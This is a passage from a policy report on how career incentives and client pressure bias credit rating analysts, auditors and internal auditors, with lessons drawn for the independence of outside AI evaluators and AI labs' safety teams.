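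Investors only partly allowed for these differences. One extra notch from a generous analyst lowered the yield on a new bond by about 0.25 percentage points, which would save a company $1.25 million a year on a $500 million issue. The market tended to reassess companies with generous analysts as riskier over the following quarters, so the generosity had probably been a mistake. A company that could choose its analyst could therefore influence its rating, even if the analyst were completely sincere.

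Analysts who had worked longer at the agency were stricter and more accurate, while those who had covered the same company for longer were more generous and less accurate. The effect of long coverage could reflect friendship with managers, hopes of a job, or the reluctance to revise earlier judgements that Prendergast and Stole predicted. *Do Credit Analysts Matter?* (Fracassi, Petry and Tate 2014), an earlier version of the paper, suggested making agencies rotate their analysts.

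### Analysts who joined companies they had rated

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose Moody's and S&P both rate a bank at A, and the Moody's analyst is about to join the bank. If S&P lowers its rating to A− while Moody's stays at A, the Moody's rating has become one notch more generous by comparison. Bad news about the bank should have reached both agencies, so it cannot easily explain the gap.

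Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 notches before changing jobs, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. This is equivalent to rating about one company in five a full notch too high. Cornaggia and colleagues found no inflation in the analysts' ratings of other companies, so the analysts had not simply become careless or optimistic before leaving. Judging by market prices, the inflated ratings had also become less informative about the companies' creditworthiness.

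An analyst who comes to admire a company may both rate it highly and want to work there, so the pattern does not prove that anyone traded a rating for a job. With Ryan Israelsen, the Cornaggias found a similar bias where no job was at stake. Analysts gave higher ratings to municipal borrowers from their home states, and analysts who had moved away were more generous than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia told Chicago Booth that she attributed this to happy memories and doubted that it was a corrupt exchange. But an inflated rating misled the investors who relied on it, whatever the analyst's motive.

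### The case that outside jobs reward accuracy

A bank that wants capable employees has little reason to hire an analyst who rates securities badly. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) tested whether banks hired the more accurate analysts. It linked 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009 and backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose securities they had personally rated.

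Kempf measured accuracy by the corrections that Moody's later made to each rating. A separate team at Moody's made these corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. She compared each analyst with colleagues who were rating similar securities at the same time. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average, which usually means better than about five-sixths of colleagues, was 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank. The chance in a given period rose from about 7% to 12.5%. Kempf got similar results when she measured accuracy by investors' losses.

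To test whether the prospect of a bank job improved analysts' work, or whether banks simply picked people who were already good, Kempf tracked how each analyst's accuracy changed as their chances of a bank job changed. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the departures of people who had joined Moody's in the same year as the analyst but rated other kinds of securities. Both methods implied that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by roughly 40%.

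In an earlier draft of the same work, Kempf (2017) found that the improvement in accuracy when banks were hiring came mainly from analysts who were already more likely to change careers. If securities had just been easier to rate at those times, all analysts should have improved. She also reported that promotions inside Moody's structured finance business, which rated these securities, were not significantly related to accuracy. Closing off jobs at banks might therefore have removed the main career reward for accurate ratings.

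An analyst could be more accurate than colleagues and still be far too generous. Moody's gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. Kempf's comparison is between analysts within the same failing system, so it cannot show how well they would have done if banks had not been paying for the ratings.

### Rewarding skill in general and favours in particular

Kempf also found evidence of favours. Generous ratings did not improve an analyst's overall chance of a bank job, but rating one bank's securities generously made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. Her findings are therefore compatible with those of Cornaggia and colleagues.

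In an invented example, an analyst rates 50 securities and is typically wrong by one notch. Three of the securities come from a bank the analyst hopes to join, and the analyst rates these too high by two notches. The average error rises only from 1.00 to 1.06 notches, so other banks still see an accurate analyst, while the favoured bank has noticed three helpful ratings. An analyst can therefore have a better record than most colleagues and still be unreliable about the one firm they hope to join.

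The studies also cover different analysts. Cornaggia and colleagues looked at those who joined companies they had rated, where favours are most likely. Kempf looked at everyone who might join a prestigious bank. In her draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired by a bank whose products they weren't rating at the time as by one whose products they were. For most of them, a general reputation for accuracy was more useful than one bank's gratitude.

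Research on other professions shows a similar split. Chicago Booth describes a study which found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had won tougher settlements than their colleagues. Ed deHaan, one of the researchers, cautioned that these lawyers might have chosen cases that were easy to win. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied more than 10,000 US patent examiners and found that those who left for industry had granted 10% to 16% more patents to the companies that hired them. The examiners were also more generous to companies near their old universities, where they might have hoped to live, so they may have favoured possible employers as well as actual ones.

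Even skilled recruits can cause harm after they move. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* reports that, for the kind of securities Kempf studied, issuers that employed more former rating analysts were more likely to get inflated ratings on new securities. Former analysts know how an agency reaches its ratings and may still have friends there. The pattern may also partly reflect issuers with weak securities being keener to hire them. If banks valued analysts partly for knowing how to get a good rating, hiring the most accurate ones would have rewarded good work at Moody's but then made the agency's job harder.

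Kempf prefers a narrow ban on analysts taking jobs at firms they have recently rated to a broad ban on working for banks. A broad ban would do more to weaken the incentive to be accurate, and might discourage good people from joining a rating agency.

### Whom Moody's promoted

*Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) studied career rewards inside Moody's. Moody's prints analysts' names and job titles on its reports, so the researchers could trace the careers of 177 analysts through more than 40,000 reports on company debt published between 2002 and 2011. They used LinkedIn to find out where departing analysts had gone. In an average year, 13.0% of analysts were promoted, and 6.6% left for a job that was no better or could not be traced.

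The researchers counted analysts as accurate if their ratings moved share prices more than most, or if S&P tended to follow them after a disagreement. They counted analysts as pessimistic if they often downgraded companies that S&P did not, or set ratings lower than a statistical model predicted. The table shows how an analyst's record in one year related to the odds of a better career outcome the next, with promotion ranked highest, then staying in the same job, then leaving.

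| Analyst's record | Odds of a better outcome |
|---|---|
| Ratings moved share prices more than most | 62% to 66% higher |
| S&P more often followed the analyst | 38% to 47% higher |
| Often downgraded when S&P did not, or rated below the model | 29% to 38% lower |
| Often upgraded when S&P did not | No clear difference |
| Made a downgrade followed by an unusually large fall in the share price | 36% to 53% lower |

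Moody's thus seems to have rewarded accuracy and penalised pessimism. The penalty for frequent downgrades remained even when the researchers took accuracy into account. Kisgen and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with those of Hong and Kubik, who found that accuracy and optimism both helped stock analysts' careers. At Moody's, though, optimism itself brought no clear reward.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone with an alarming finding. Analysts whose downgrades shocked the market had worse careers, even though those downgrades gave investors important new information. Kisgen and colleagues suggest that Moody's may prefer its analysts to release bad news gradually. An AI evaluator who finds a serious and unexpected danger shortly before a launch cannot release the news gradually.

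The promotion and departure rates fit the idea that an established reputation makes dissent safer. Of analysts who were accurate on both measures and pessimistic on one, 36.1% were promoted the next year and none left. Of those who were inaccurate and pessimistic on both measures, none were promoted and a third left. These groups were probably small, so the exact percentages mean little.

Downgraded companies were also about 50% more likely to get a new analyst the next year, even excluding cases where the old analyst had left Moody's. The new analysts were no more generous than the old ones, but an analyst who expects to lose clients after downgrading them still has a reason to hesitate to downgrade one.

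These results come from one agency, and other explanations are possible. A downgrade can trigger loan clauses that worsen a company's finances, so Moody's might have disliked frequent downgrades regardless of its fees. It might also have valued social skills that pessimistic analysts happened to lack. But a former senior vice president of Moody's told the SEC that managers regarded analysts who did not keep issuers happy as "troublesome". This is only one person's account, but it fits the pattern of promotions.

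The SEC began annual audits of the agencies in September 2007, checking whether they followed their own stated methods, not whether their ratings were right. Afterwards, accuracy seemed to matter less for promotion at Moody's, though the drop was only partly statistically significant and the financial crisis began at about the same time. Still, it is a warning for laws such as SB 53, which hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks, because a company can reward staff for following a procedure without rewarding them for being right.

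### Reviewing the work of analysts who leave

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, requires rating agencies to conduct "look-back" reviews. When an analyst leaves for a company he or she recently helped rate, or for a bank that sold the rated securities, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. Agencies must also report such moves to the SEC. Using these filings, Sunlight Foundation's *Moody’s has most employees leaving through revolving door* counted 82 Moody's employees who had gone to companies they used to rate, more than at any other agency.

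A look-back review leaves the analyst free to take the job, so it preserves the incentive that Kempf found. It could also deter favours, because the analyst knows that someone will re-examine the ratings after the move. But direct evidence that the reviews work is hard to find, and Kempf ended her sample in 2009 to avoid the period after the law changed. The disclosures have been more clearly useful, since Cornaggia and colleagues relied on them to identify analysts who had gone to work for companies they had rated.

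A reviewer would struggle to detect the typical favour in any single case, because the average inflation was about 0.2 notches and honest agencies often differ by a whole notch or more. If the difference between two agencies' ratings typically varies by about one notch, reliably detecting an average tilt of 0.2 notches would take roughly 200 independent comparisons. An analyst covers only 10 to 20 companies, and usually just one of them is the new employer. A look-back review could reveal a blatant favour, but researchers can detect the ordinary kind only by pooling many analysts' records.

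The agency conducting the review also has a conflict of interest, because the company whose rating it is re-examining may still be a paying client and admitting that the rating was inflated would embarrass the agency. The review also starts only if the company hires the analyst, so if an analyst does a bank favours but never gets the job, no one has to review the bank's rating.

### What an AI lab would have to record

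AI companies and outside evaluators could copy some of these practices without identifying anyone publicly. A committee could vote on a risk rating, or a second team could assess the same model separately. Other practices depend on knowing who made each judgement and what happened to that person's career.

| Aim | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Re-examine a departing evaluator's work on the new employer | Who made each judgement and when; the person's next job |
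| Detect favours to future employers | The same, plus another body's rating of the same models |
| Test whether accurate evaluators get better jobs | Names, job histories, and later corrections or outcomes |
| Test whether a company promotes fewer dissenters | Each person's view before discussion; promotions and reassignments |

Some of this information is already public. Anthropic named both the writers and the reviewers of its pilot sabotage report, and METR's review of the misalignment section in August's risk report also had named authors. If companies printed names and job titles on every risk report, as Moody's does on its ratings, outsiders could follow many careers without access to personnel files. But a name on an alarming report makes its author an easier target. A company could avoid this by giving the names to an outside body that keeps them confidential.

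Moody's reports give the rating its committee approved, so readers can't tell an analyst who proposed a downgrade and lost the vote from one who never objected. To study dissent at an AI lab, researchers would need, besides the names on finished reports, each evaluator's own rating, written down before the discussion began.

Testing whether employers reward accuracy would be harder. Kempf had thousands of ratings with later corrections, but few judgements about catastrophe will ever be proved right or wrong. Evaluators also make smaller predictions that someone can check, such as how well a model will perform a task after further training. A lab could record these and see who is usually right, although skill at such predictions may not carry over to predicting rare disasters.

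Kempf's reassuring result also depended on a wide market for analysts' skills. METR has assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a METR researcher who moves to a leading American lab would very probably join one that METR had evaluated. If that researcher had worked on all four companies, Kempf's narrow ban would exclude the same four employers as a broad one, and would remove much of the career reward for being accurate.

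## Company auditors: lost clients, length of service and rotation

Auditors check whether a company's published accounts follow accounting rules. As with credit ratings, the company pays for the check and can hire someone else the next year. Moody's analysts were more likely to lose coverage of a company after they downgraded it, and Carl Bass, an accountant at Arthur Andersen, lost his role in advising on the Enron audit after Enron complained about him. Researchers have measured how delivering bad news harms auditors, and governments have tried to weaken the relationship between auditors and clients by limiting how long an auditor can keep the same client.

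### Carl Bass and Enron

Andersen had audited Enron, a Houston energy company, since 1985. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a July 2002 U.S. Senate subcommittee report. Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions.

Bass began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999. In 2000 he questioned a plan to record a $50 million gain on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster, but Enron's treatment went through. The Los Angeles Times article *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* reported that he was also uneasy about Enron using its own stock to back some contracts. His most serious objections concerned the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its results. In early 2001 two of them were in trouble, and Enron wanted to pool all four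 so that gains in the healthy two would cover losses in the others. This would let it avoid reporting a $300 million loss for the quarter. Bass and a colleague concluded that the rules still required Enron to treat each one separately. The audit team, led by David Duncan, then approved a different method, which Bass also rejected.

Andersen took Bass off Enron matters in March 2001, at Enron's request. Fox News reported that Bass testified at Andersen's trial in May 2002 that Enron had called him too "cynical" about its transactions. Bass said Duncan told him he had appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf, but Rick Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had refused. Bass had already lost auditing duties at an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company thought him "too rule-oriented". Internal documents that Congress released in April 2002 include an Andersen executive's handwritten note,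 "Client sees need to replace Carl".

Bass had not taken his objections to Enron. In an email quoted by Fox News, he wrote that he was "perplexed as to how the client even knows I was consulted". Someone had evidently told Enron that the unwelcome advice came from him. The Houston audit team had also written memos wrongly stating that Bass supported parts of the Raptor accounting, and did not correct them until autumn 2001. Until then, anyone searching the files for dissent could have counted him as agreeing.

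Enron's directors told the Senate subcommittee that they had not known about Bass's removal or Andersen's worries. Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. When a senator asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, Jaedicke said no and added that "they would not last very long if they did that."

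In September and October 2001, Andersen concluded that Bass had been right and told Enron to correct its accounts. Enron removed about $1 billion from its shareholders' equity and filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Few dissenters are proved right so clearly and so soon, but this did not fully protect Bass's career. The Texas board that licenses accountants later revoked the licences of Bass and another former Andersen partner over their Enron audits, and the case was still in dispute in January 2011, according to the Associated Press article *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

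The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* concerned an older entity called Chewco. Enron could leave Chewco out of its accounts only if independent investors had $11.49 million of their own money at risk, or 3% of Chewco's capital. The board alleged that a partnership controlled by Enron had funded reserves covering more than half of that sum. Bass could have been right about the Raptors and still have done poor work on Chewco. But some experts were stunned that Texas had punished him so severely, and CBS News carried an Associated Press report in which a former accounting professor said Bass deserved a medal.

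Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so keeping Enron happy was not worth risking the firm's reputation. But Enron was the Houston office's largest client, and the career of David Duncan, the partner who led the audit, depended on keeping the client far more than Andersen's survival seemed to. Later research has therefore looked at individual offices and partners.

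### What a critical opinion costs an office

Since 2004 US law has required auditors of larger listed companies to judge those companies' internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. If an auditor finds a serious flaw, called a material weakness, it must issue an adverse opinion. A company can receive one even when its accounts are correct, because the opinion is a warning that something could go wrong. This makes an adverse opinion closer than most audit findings to an AI evaluator's warning about a model that has not yet caused harm.

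*Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly afterwards. An earlier version of the study covered 885 local offices of 358 firms over 13 years. Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses* reports that total fees at offices that issued at least one adverse opinion in a year grew about 8% less the next year than they would have otherwise. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Study* (2019) put the reduction for each additional opinion at about 2.2%.

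Cowle and Rowe found slower growth even among clients that had not received an adverse opinion. They checked this because companies with weak controls are poor clients, which often change auditors or run short of money, and that alone might have explained the slower growth. They also found that companies at high risk of an adverse opinion avoided offices known for issuing them and chose more lenient ones. A declining local economy would not easily explain this, though it could produce both weak controls and slow growth among an office's other clients.

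AI companies also choose their outside evaluators. A company that expected an alarming finding could invite an evaluator with a milder record, and a stricter evaluator might never learn why it was not asked. Anthropic gains some credibility from choosing METR, which has criticised it several times, but a less confident company might not want to choose a critic.

### What it costs the partner

Each audit has a lead partner, who signs off on the work and is usually a co-owner of the firm. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that audit firms were significantly more likely to reassign partners who had given any client an adverse opinion in the previous year. These partners ended up with less prestigious clients who paid lower fees. In a 2023 version of the study reported by CFO Dive, fees across their portfolios grew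 by 9% less on average.

Bakke and colleagues thought that poor work was unlikely to explain the pattern, though a bad audit could give a firm good reason to reassign a partner. According to Thomson Reuters, the consequences were greatest when the opinion was more subjective and the client more important. A partner who reports a subjective problem has less evidence to cite when the client complains that another auditor would have judged it differently. Most judgements about catastrophic AI risk are at least as subjective as an opinion on a company's controls.

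At the four largest audit firms in Sweden, partners with more clients, or larger ones, earned more. Winning clients was clearly associated with higher pay at three of the firms, but losing a client was associated with lower pay at only one. Partners also earned less after misjudging whether a client was likely to survive.

Audit firms say they have since given quality more weight. NTU, a university in Singapore, reports that promotion and job security for partners increasingly depend on good audits, and that firms have introduced financial penalties for bad ones (NTU, 2026). Such policies help a dissenting partner only if the firm treats an adverse opinion as a sign of good work. Bakke and colleagues concluded that US firms responded more strongly to the need to keep good relations with clients than to pressure from regulators or concern for their reputation.

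### Whether long service makes auditors lenient

An auditor who has worked with the same managers for years may come to trust them too much, or may want to keep the fees. The auditor may also be reluctant to find an error in accounts he or she approved in earlier years, as Prendergast and Stole's model of managers would predict. Federsel (2024) explains in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* that a new auditor could overcome these problems by looking at the accounts afresh.

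The argument against rotation is that a new auditor does not yet know how the business makes money, which estimates its managers tend to stretch or where past errors occurred, and so has to rely more on what those managers say. Enron's finances were so complicated that a new auditor might have needed years to understand them.

Studies of US audit failures mostly support the second argument. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that, among companies that went bankrupt, auditors had more often failed to warn of the danger when they were in their early years with the client. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that they became more common after long service. But in Australia, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that individual audit partners who had served a client for a long time were less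 likely to warn that it might fail.

The early failures may have a cause other than the auditor being new. Suppose troubled companies change auditors more often and are also more likely to have a failed audit. Failures would then be more common in an auditor's first years with a client, even if auditors were equally good in every year.

| | Troubled companies | Sound companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 900 |
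| Change auditor each year | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a failed audit, whoever does it | 5% | 0.5% |
| New clients this year | 30 | 45 |

Troubled companies make up 40% of the new clients but only about 8% of the rest. Audits would fail about 2.3% of the time in the first year and 0.8% in later years, even if the auditor's experience made no difference. Young companies create a similar problem, since they tend to be riskier and cannot have had the same auditor for long. Researchers try to adjust for these differences, but they know less about a company's condition than its auditor does.

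Many outside assessments of AI companies are too short for long service to be a concern. Transluce is at OpenAI for only six weeks, so it has to do its work while still new to the company. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so it knows the company better but also has a relationship to protect.

### Replacing the partner

Compulsory rotation is better evidence than voluntary changes of auditor, because auditors leave on a fixed schedule and companies in trouble are no more likely than others to get a new one. The rules can require a new partner from the same audit firm or a new firm altogether.

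In the United States, audit partners must hand over a client after five years. Confidential data held by the US audit regulator show no general decline in audit quality the longer a partner stays with a client, and little improvement when a new partner takes over. Fees rise and hours fall over the five years. Audit firms seem to prepare carefully for each handover, which may prevent the worst mistakes and make it harder to see any effect of changing partners.

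Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found signs that new audit partners take a fresh look at US companies' accounts. New errors were about as frequent after a partner change as before, but companies discovered and corrected more old ones. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the corrections that auditors in China required before companies published their accounts. These corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. Departing partners may have been more careful because they knew that a colleague would soon go through their work. Look-back reviews of rating analysts are meant to have a similar effect, but partner rotation happens on a known date, whatever the partner does next.

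These results conflict partly because researchers measure different things. If an auditor misses an error in year six and a successor finds it in year seven, researchers who count errors when they are discovered can read it as evidence against changing auditors or as evidence that the successor was vigilant. Those who count errors when they first occurred will attribute it to the first auditor. The Chinese data avoid some of this confusion because they include errors that auditors caught before publication.

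### Replacing the whole firm in Europe

A new partner from the same firm takes over the existing files and methods and works for an employer that wants to keep the client. Since 2016 the European Union has required banks, insurers and listed companies to replace the audit firm as well, usually after ten years. The table compares the main rules.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | Five years, then five away | Seven years, then three away |
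| Audit firm | No limit | Ten years; countries may allow up to 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Wait before the firm can return | None | Four years |
| Auditor who joins the client | The firm may lose the client for a year | Key partners must wait two years before taking a senior post |

Andersen had audited Enron for 16 years when the company collapsed, so a ten-year limit would have removed it in about 1995, two years before Enron set up Chewco. The American limit on partners would have been less useful, because Duncan had led the audit since 1997 and 2001 would have been his fifth year.

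A study published by ECMI, a European research institute on capital markets, found that the EU's reforms had increased auditors' independence. Members of company audit committees thought rotation had also improved audit quality, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. Committee members are not neutral, since they choose the new auditor, but they see much audit work that outsiders do not.

Other results are less favourable. In the Netherlands, errors were more likely in first-year audits. Audit firms there also offered discounts to win large, prestigious clients, which may have made the problem worse because lower fees pay for fewer hours of work. Yet Dutch auditors and others involved in audits had come to support a rule that was controversial when the country adopted it. In Portugal, listed companies' shares performed better after a compulsory change of audit firm, but not after a change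 of partner. That suggests investors trusted the new firms more, but it is little evidence of whether the accounts were more accurate.

Even studies of a single country can disagree. Italy introduced compulsory rotation of audit firms in the 1970s, so researchers have decades of experience to study. Federsel cites work by Corbella and colleagues (2015) that links rotation there to better audits, while Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that audit quality was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. Both findings could be right if new firms start badly but eventually do better than the old ones would have. Studies also measure quality differently, using accounting estimates, corrected errors or investors' reactions. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies, so the disagreement is not due to a shortage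 of research.

Rotation has done little to reduce the dominance of the Big Four, the largest audit firms. The EU hoped that smaller firms would win some of the contracts up for renewal. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* points out that more frequent competition could equally favour the firms with the most resources. ECMI found that companies often invited smaller firms to bid, but that those firms were less likely to win when the company was large or complex.

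An AI company that had to replace its evaluator would have even fewer options than a company replacing its auditor, because few organisations can assess a leading model in depth. Replacing individual researchers within METR would be easier, but the new ones would still work for an organisation that needs access to the same companies.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after two large companies, Enron and WorldCom, collapsed. The profession's own rules had let a lead partner work on the same company's audit for seven years. The act cut this to five and applied the same limit to the partner who reviews the lead partner's work. It also banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. More than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, in 2000 was for consulting.

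Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year cooling-off rule restricts the audit firm, whereas the rule for bank examiners bars the examiner from taking the job. An auditor may become a client's chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer, but the audit firm then cannot audit that company if the person worked on its audit in the year before the new audit began. The firm stands to lose the fees, so it has a reason to discourage such moves. A similar rule for AI would bar METR from assessing Anthropic for a time after one of METR's evaluators took a senior post there.

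The one-year rule would not have stopped Causey from joining Enron and later demanding Bass's removal. He had worked on the Enron audit at Andersen and moved to Enron in 1991, about ten years before that demand. Such long-standing ties are not always harmful. When a former partner of the audit firm sits on a client's audit committee, the company is less likely to dismiss the firm, but the audits also tend to be better and cheaper, perhaps because the former partner knows what to ask for.

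Sarbanes-Oxley also made audit committees of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the audit firm at listed companies. Auditors must tell the committee about important accounting disagreements with management. Under these rules, Causey could still complain about an adviser, but he could no longer replace the firm. The committee can protect an auditor only if it hears about the auditor's troubles, and nobody told Enron's audit committee about Bass.

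Cowle and Rowe's evidence comes from the years after these rules took effect, when audit committees chose the auditors. Offices that issued more adverse opinions still grew more slowly. Committee members are independent of management, but an adverse opinion embarrasses them too, because they are responsible for overseeing the company's controls.

### Inspecting the auditors

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and can punish audit firms. Until then, accountants had mostly policed themselves. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients annually and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors examine the files of selected audits and publish the deficiencies they find, without naming the clients. They keep their criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

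Inspection gives auditors a reason to be strict that does not depend on clients. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had found more faults in their work on internal controls. The additional opinions went to companies whose accounts contained errors at the time, so the auditors seem to have become more accurate and not just more cautious. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors were doing more work.

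Inspectors influence audit firms even though clients seem to react little to inspection reports. DeFond and Lennox note evidence that US auditors do not lose significant market share after critical reports, and that auditors often regard the criticisms as differences of professional judgement. An audit office can therefore lose more business by criticising its clients than its firm loses when the PCAOB criticises the firm. No comparable body appears to inspect the work of METR or other AI evaluators, so an evaluator who is lenient with a company faces no similar check.

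In 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on requiring US companies to change audit firms, but it dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted in July 2013 to forbid such a rule. Later in the decade, KPMG, one of the Big Four, recruited PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Some senior people at KPMG used the lists to have the files reviewed before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and other misconduct, the same amount Goldman Sachs had paid over the New York Fed's documents.

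## Internal auditors and bank risk officers: reviewers on the company's payroll

Internal auditors and bank risk officers are closer to the position of an AI lab's own safety team than outside audit firms are. They check the work of their only employer, while an outside firm that loses a client still has others. Researchers have studied whether internal auditors go easier on managers they hope to join, and whether banks with more powerful risk officers avoid the worst losses.

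### Two bosses

Internal auditors can examine almost anything their company does, not just its published accounts. For example, they can check whether it pays for goods that never arrived or whether former staff can still log in to its computers. They write up the problems they find and ask the responsible managers to fix them.

The head of internal audit usually reports to both an executive and the board of directors. The executive handles daily matters such as expenses and personnel, while the board, usually through its audit committee, approves the audit plan and budget. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board should authorise the appointment and removal of the head of audit, and should meet that person at least once a year with no executives present. But the board only has to give "input" on the head's pay and performance review, so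 executives can still influence both.

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of audit in late 2025. At listed companies outside finance, 95% answered mainly to the board or its audit committee for their audit work. For daily administration, only 9% answered to the chief executive, as the Institute of Internal Auditors prefers, while 78% answered to the chief financial officer, who is responsible for many of the records that internal auditors check. Anthropic's stress-testing team has a similar problem because it belongs to the research staff whose work it reviews.

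Executives can also control an audit team through its budget. In the survey, 59% of audit heads whose work was closely aligned with company strategy said they had enough money, compared with 29% of those whose work was only somewhat aligned. Auditors may get more money when they examine what executives want examined, though it may also be that well-run companies both fund their audits well and align them with strategy.

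The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* describes research that found cruder forms of pressure, including threats of dismissal, physical threats, and cuts to audit staff and budgets. In a case recounted in FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity*, the IT director of a large US retailer wanted key findings deleted from a report on serious technical problems. The head of audit reported them anyway, and credited the quality of the team's evidence for the outcome.

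### A training post for managers

Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. Recruits spend a few years checking different parts of the business and then help run one of them. More than half of companies with an internal audit department hire auditors for this purpose or send existing staff there briefly before promoting them, according to *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011). Unlike outside auditors who rotate off a client, these internal auditors go on to join the managers they have been judging.

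The practice has attractions. Someone who has audited several departments knows how the business works, and ambitious graduates may be more willing to take an audit job that leads to other posts. Managers also seem to take trainees' advice more seriously. *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 355 heads of audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from auditors in a training post. Experiments with 147 executives confirmed this. The main reason was that the executives thought these auditors had more natural ability.

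Messier and colleagues found that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training post. In an experiment, outside auditors considered the trainees as competent as other internal auditors but less objective. An outside auditor who trusts the internal team less has to do more of the checking, which would explain the higher fees. These findings show what outside auditors believe about trainees, and those beliefs could be wrong.

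In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) interviewed 11 heads of audit and two audit committee chairs about how moving auditors into management might affect financial reporting, then tested the answers on company data. Companies that did this had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. The difference was smaller where the audit team had stable leadership or where the audit committee or management supervised it closely.

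Career incentives are only one possible reason for the lower quality. Trainees also leave just as they are becoming experienced, and companies that run such schemes may differ in other ways. A shortage of experience would explain the reported benefit of stable leadership at least as well as a conflict of interest would.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two audit teams each find 100 problems. Career auditors report 90 of them and managers fix half, or 45. Trainees report only 70, but managers respect them more and fix 70% of those, or 49. The company fixes more problems when trainees do the audit, but it could still be worse off if the 30 they left out were the ones that would most have annoyed a future boss.

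The conflict is sharper when the head of audit holds the job only temporarily. A finance executive who runs internal audit for two years may have worked for the finance chief before and may do so again. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* reports the Institute's advice that the audit committee should help choose and evaluate such a person, and look closely at how thoroughly the team audits the person's former department.

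### What auditors do when a promotion is at stake

Experiments can separate the effect of career incentives from differences between companies, because the researchers decide which auditors expect a promotion. *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised?* (Rose, Rose and Norman, 2013) gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management wanted to use an aggressive method of recognising revenue that makes sales look better than they are. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management.

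Rose and colleagues also varied how much control the board had over these promotions, expecting that a stronger board might protect the auditors. But auditors were less objective when the board had more control. In *Discussion of ‘Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised’* (Koonce, 2013), Lisa Koonce questioned whether the experiment captured how companies really work. Her criticism matters because an auditor reading a case has no real promotion to lose and may know little about the imaginary board.

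An earlier experiment had also cast doubt on having auditors report to the board. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud. The auditors rated the risk lower when reporting to the audit committee than when reporting to management, and said that reporting a high risk to the committee felt more personally threatening. A warning to management can stay private, but one to the committee may embarrass managers in front of the board, and the auditor still has to work with them.

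*An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground and Reporting Lines* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) found that reporting to the board's audit committee can reduce management's influence on auditors' risk ratings. In the experiment, 79 experienced auditors from the gambling industry assessed an investment that management favoured and the audit committee did not. When internal audit was a training ground for management, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee. The reporting line made no significant difference when internal audit was not a training ground.

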